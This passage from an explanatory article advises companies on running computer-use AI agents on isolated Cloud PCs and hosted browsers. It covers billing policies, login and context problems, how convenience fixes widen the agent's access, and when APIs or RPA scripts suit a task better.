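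Administrators control this spending through spending policies in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Each policy sets which users it covers, which services they can use and which billing method it uses, according to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*. If no policy covers the agent's user account when an application requests a Cloud PC, the checkout fails, and Marcussen warns that this looks like a broken agent.

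Companies that give an agent its own account can easily end up with a spending policy for the finance department that covers every clerk but leaves out the agent that works for them. Adding the agent to the Finance group could fix the billing, but it would also give the agent access to that group's folders. Marcussen recommends applying the spending policy to a security group of agent users, which avoids the problem as long as the company doesn't use the same group to grant access to files.

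By default, new services join a policy as Microsoft releases them, so a policy for all users can fund Cloud PCs before anyone has decided to use them. Niiranen suggests it would be reckless to leave this setting on. A usage limit is also useful, because an agent stuck in a loop at five seconds per step would use $36 of credits an hour. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits* lists usage thresholds among the administrator's controls.

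Once existing customers move a pool to the new billing, they can't switch it back to the older plan, so it's safer to test the new billing on a small pool first. If an administrator turns the service off in the older plan, Microsoft refuses every checkout until someone links the pools to an active plan and reprovisions them.

### Lost time, context and compatibility

Checking out a machine, opening programs and signing in all take time, which matters most for short tasks. For example, an employee could probably find one delivery date before the agent reached the right page.

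A clean machine also lacks context. An employee's PC might hold a half-finished spreadsheet, a saved filter in the accounting client, and an email explaining that a colleague has disputed an invoice. An agent that can't see the email may enter the invoice as if it were undisputed. The employee can attach the relevant files to the request, but has to remember which ones the agent needs.

Some websites apply extra checks to visitors from cloud data centres because automated traffic often comes from there. They may show a puzzle, ask for another login code or block the visit. A machine that starts without cookies also looks like a new device each time. An employee opening the same site from the office might face none of these obstacles. OpenAI cryptographically signs its cloud browser's requests, which can help, but only on websites that check for the signature.

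Company login rules can also block the agent. Many companies accept logins only from machines they manage, which excludes a vendor's hosted browser. A customer commenting on gauravanand's announcement of Researcher with Computer Use described trying to check mock-ups and dashboards with the feature. This required an Entra login, and the company's policy rejected external devices. This single report is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

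### How the fixes bring access back

The same customer asked how to get around the rule, and whether Researcher could use the employee's account by default. Using that account would have solved the login problem by removing the separation between the agent and the employee's account. Most of the other losses can also be fixed by removing some of the isolation.

| Problem | Common fix | What the agent can reach afterwards |
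|---|---|---|
| The agent has to log in to each company application | Single sign-on | Every connected application that its account can open |
| An internal system is out of reach | A private network connection, such as the on-premises access preview | Any internal system that the route and the account permit |
| Logins and settings disappear after each session | A saved browser profile or a persistent Cloud PC | Logins, and on a persistent machine files, from earlier tasks |
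| The agent lacks background information | A connection to email and company files | Messages and documents that have nothing to do with the task |

Each fix is reasonable by itself. Microsoft's *Video Demo*, for example, cites single sign-on and central management as reasons why Cloud PC pools suit production and the hosted browser does not. But if a company adopts all four fixes, its agent has much of an employee's access, despite having its own screen and machine. Companies also tend to add the fixes one at a time, each after a task fails, so nobody may ever review the agent's total access.

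Relaxing the login rule is probably the worst fix. If the company started accepting unmanaged machines so that the agent could log in, an attacker with a stolen password could log in from one too. It would be safer to run the agent on a Cloud PC that the company manages, with an account that can open only the dashboards. For mock-ups, the employee could upload the images.

### Evidence on adoption and results

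There is little public evidence on how many companies run agents on isolated machines, or how much time this saves them. Microsoft's November announcement includes a testimonial from the chief executive of Eido, which sells agents that test software on Windows 365 for Agents. He says that using the service with Microsoft Foundry can "dramatically increase engineering productivity" but gives no figures. Microsoft also says that its own business operations team uses the service to process high-volume transactions faster. The announcement's testimonials from Chevron and lululemon concern Cloud PCs for employees rather than agents.

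Microsoft's larger numbers cover much more than computer use. The company said tens of millions of agents had appeared in the Agent 365 registry within two months of its preview, though Tech Times notes that nobody has independently audited the figure. The registry counts many kinds of agents, and a registered agent may do very little work. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*, the number of Copilot customers on usage-based billing rose by more than 75% in one quarter, but that figure also covers services unrelated to Cloud PCs.

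In a trial by Britain's tax authority, employees estimated that Microsoft 365 Copilot saved them about an hour a week on average. Observer points out that only 45% of the staff randomly given a licence answered the survey, and those who found the tool useful may have been more willing to reply. The trial also tested Copilot in general, so it can't support a business case for isolated agents.

A company therefore has to run its own trial. Microsoft offers 50 free hours of Cloud PC time for published Copilot Studio agents that run by themselves, enough for 60 runs of the 50-minute invoice job if Microsoft counts the actual minutes. The trial should record how many invoices the agent enters correctly and how long a clerk spends checking them, because these will probably matter more than the machine's price.

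### When an API or a script is better

An application programming interface (API) lets software exchange data with a program without using its screen. If a program has an API that covers the task, using it is usually the best choice, because it is faster and the company can often limit it to particular records and actions. Copilot Studio has more than 1,500 ready-made connectors to APIs, according to *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* (Seethi and Nguyen, 2026).

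When there is no API, a company can use robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script clicks and types through fixed steps. Seethi and Nguyen, both product managers at Microsoft, recommend RPA when screens rarely change, the rules are clear, speed matters or the work is critical. They recommend computer use when screens vary, the next step requires judgement, or mistakes do little harm, as in read-only tasks. RPA and computer use also work well together, with the script doing the routine work and an agent taking over when the script fails.

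A script that doesn't use a model sends no screenshots to a model provider, and text planted in the material it reads can't give it new instructions. It still needs an account with few permissions, because one wrong rule in the script can cause the same mistake in every record.

### Public web research

A hosted browser with no logins, connected apps or company files is the least exposed design. In Researcher, this means leaving Work data off. Copilot Studio's hosted browser is suitable only for trials.

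The agent's search terms can still give away confidential plans. The agent can also repeat false claims from the pages it reads, so someone has to check the sources in its report.

A company that needs the same public figures every morning, such as exchange rates, should download them with a script or through the data provider's API. If a task needs only the text of web pages, an ordinary search tool can do it without a computer-use agent.

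### A supplier's website with a login

A hosted browser is enough here too, if the agent has its own account on the supplier's site and no company login. The account should be able to view orders, and to place them only if the task requires it. The login should end when the task does, so ChatGPT users should clear the site's data afterwards.

To run this as a nightly job in Copilot Studio, a company needs a Cloud PC pool instead. The pool's single sign-on is a disadvantage here, so the agent should sign in to Windows with an account that can't open SharePoint or a mailbox with company data.

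The agent can still misuse its access to the supplier account, and it can leak any data it holds through the site's message form. If the site challenges visitors from cloud IP addresses, the company should ask the supplier to allow the agent and check that the site's terms permit automated visits.

Many suppliers can provide orders and invoices as a data file or through an API, which avoids the login page. RPA is a good substitute if the site's layout is stable. An agent is most useful when a company buys from dozens of suppliers with different websites, because someone would otherwise have to write and maintain a script for each one.

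### An internal legacy application

A Cloud PC from a pool is normally the least exposed choice. The agent should have its own account, a network route only to that application's server, and a role in the program with a reduced entry screen. A firewall should block all other addresses except those the Cloud PC needs to operate. If the program needs special hardware or a configuration that a Cloud PC can't provide, the company can register its own machine, but must then secure and reset that machine itself.

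The model still receives everything the program displays, and a reset doesn't correct a wrong entry. For payments and changes to bank details, a clerk should approve each entry before it takes effect.

RPA is worth serious consideration here because old programs rarely change their screens. Entering invoices in a fixed format meets nearly all of Microsoft's conditions for RPA. Some old programs can also import a data file, which is simpler. An agent could then handle only the exceptions, such as an invoice with a missing order number. If one invoice in ten needed the agent, the $30 in agent charges would fall to about $3.

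### An employee's local files

The best design depends on whether the task needs a graphical program. For renaming, sorting or converting files, a process container from Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can limit the agent's code to one folder and block its network access, if the developer runs all of the agent's file operations inside it.

If the agent has to click through a desktop program, a session container or agent workspace keeps the employee's screen out of its screenshots. In agent workspace, the employee should set the six known folders to "Never allow" and share a separate folder with copies of the files the agent needs. Agent workspace is still experimental, so a company may prefer to move the copies to a Cloud PC. The agent then runs on a separate machine, which is especially useful for files from strangers, but the documents leave the employee's PC.

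In all of these designs, the agent can damage the files it works on, and the model receives the contents of any file the agent reads. Giving the agent copies protects the original files. For confidential documents, the company has to check the model provider's terms or use a model that runs on its own computers.

A short script is better than an agent when the rule is simple, such as adding the date to 500 file names. An AI model can write the script from a description and a few invented file names. The employee can then read it, test it on copies and run it without giving an agent access to the folder.
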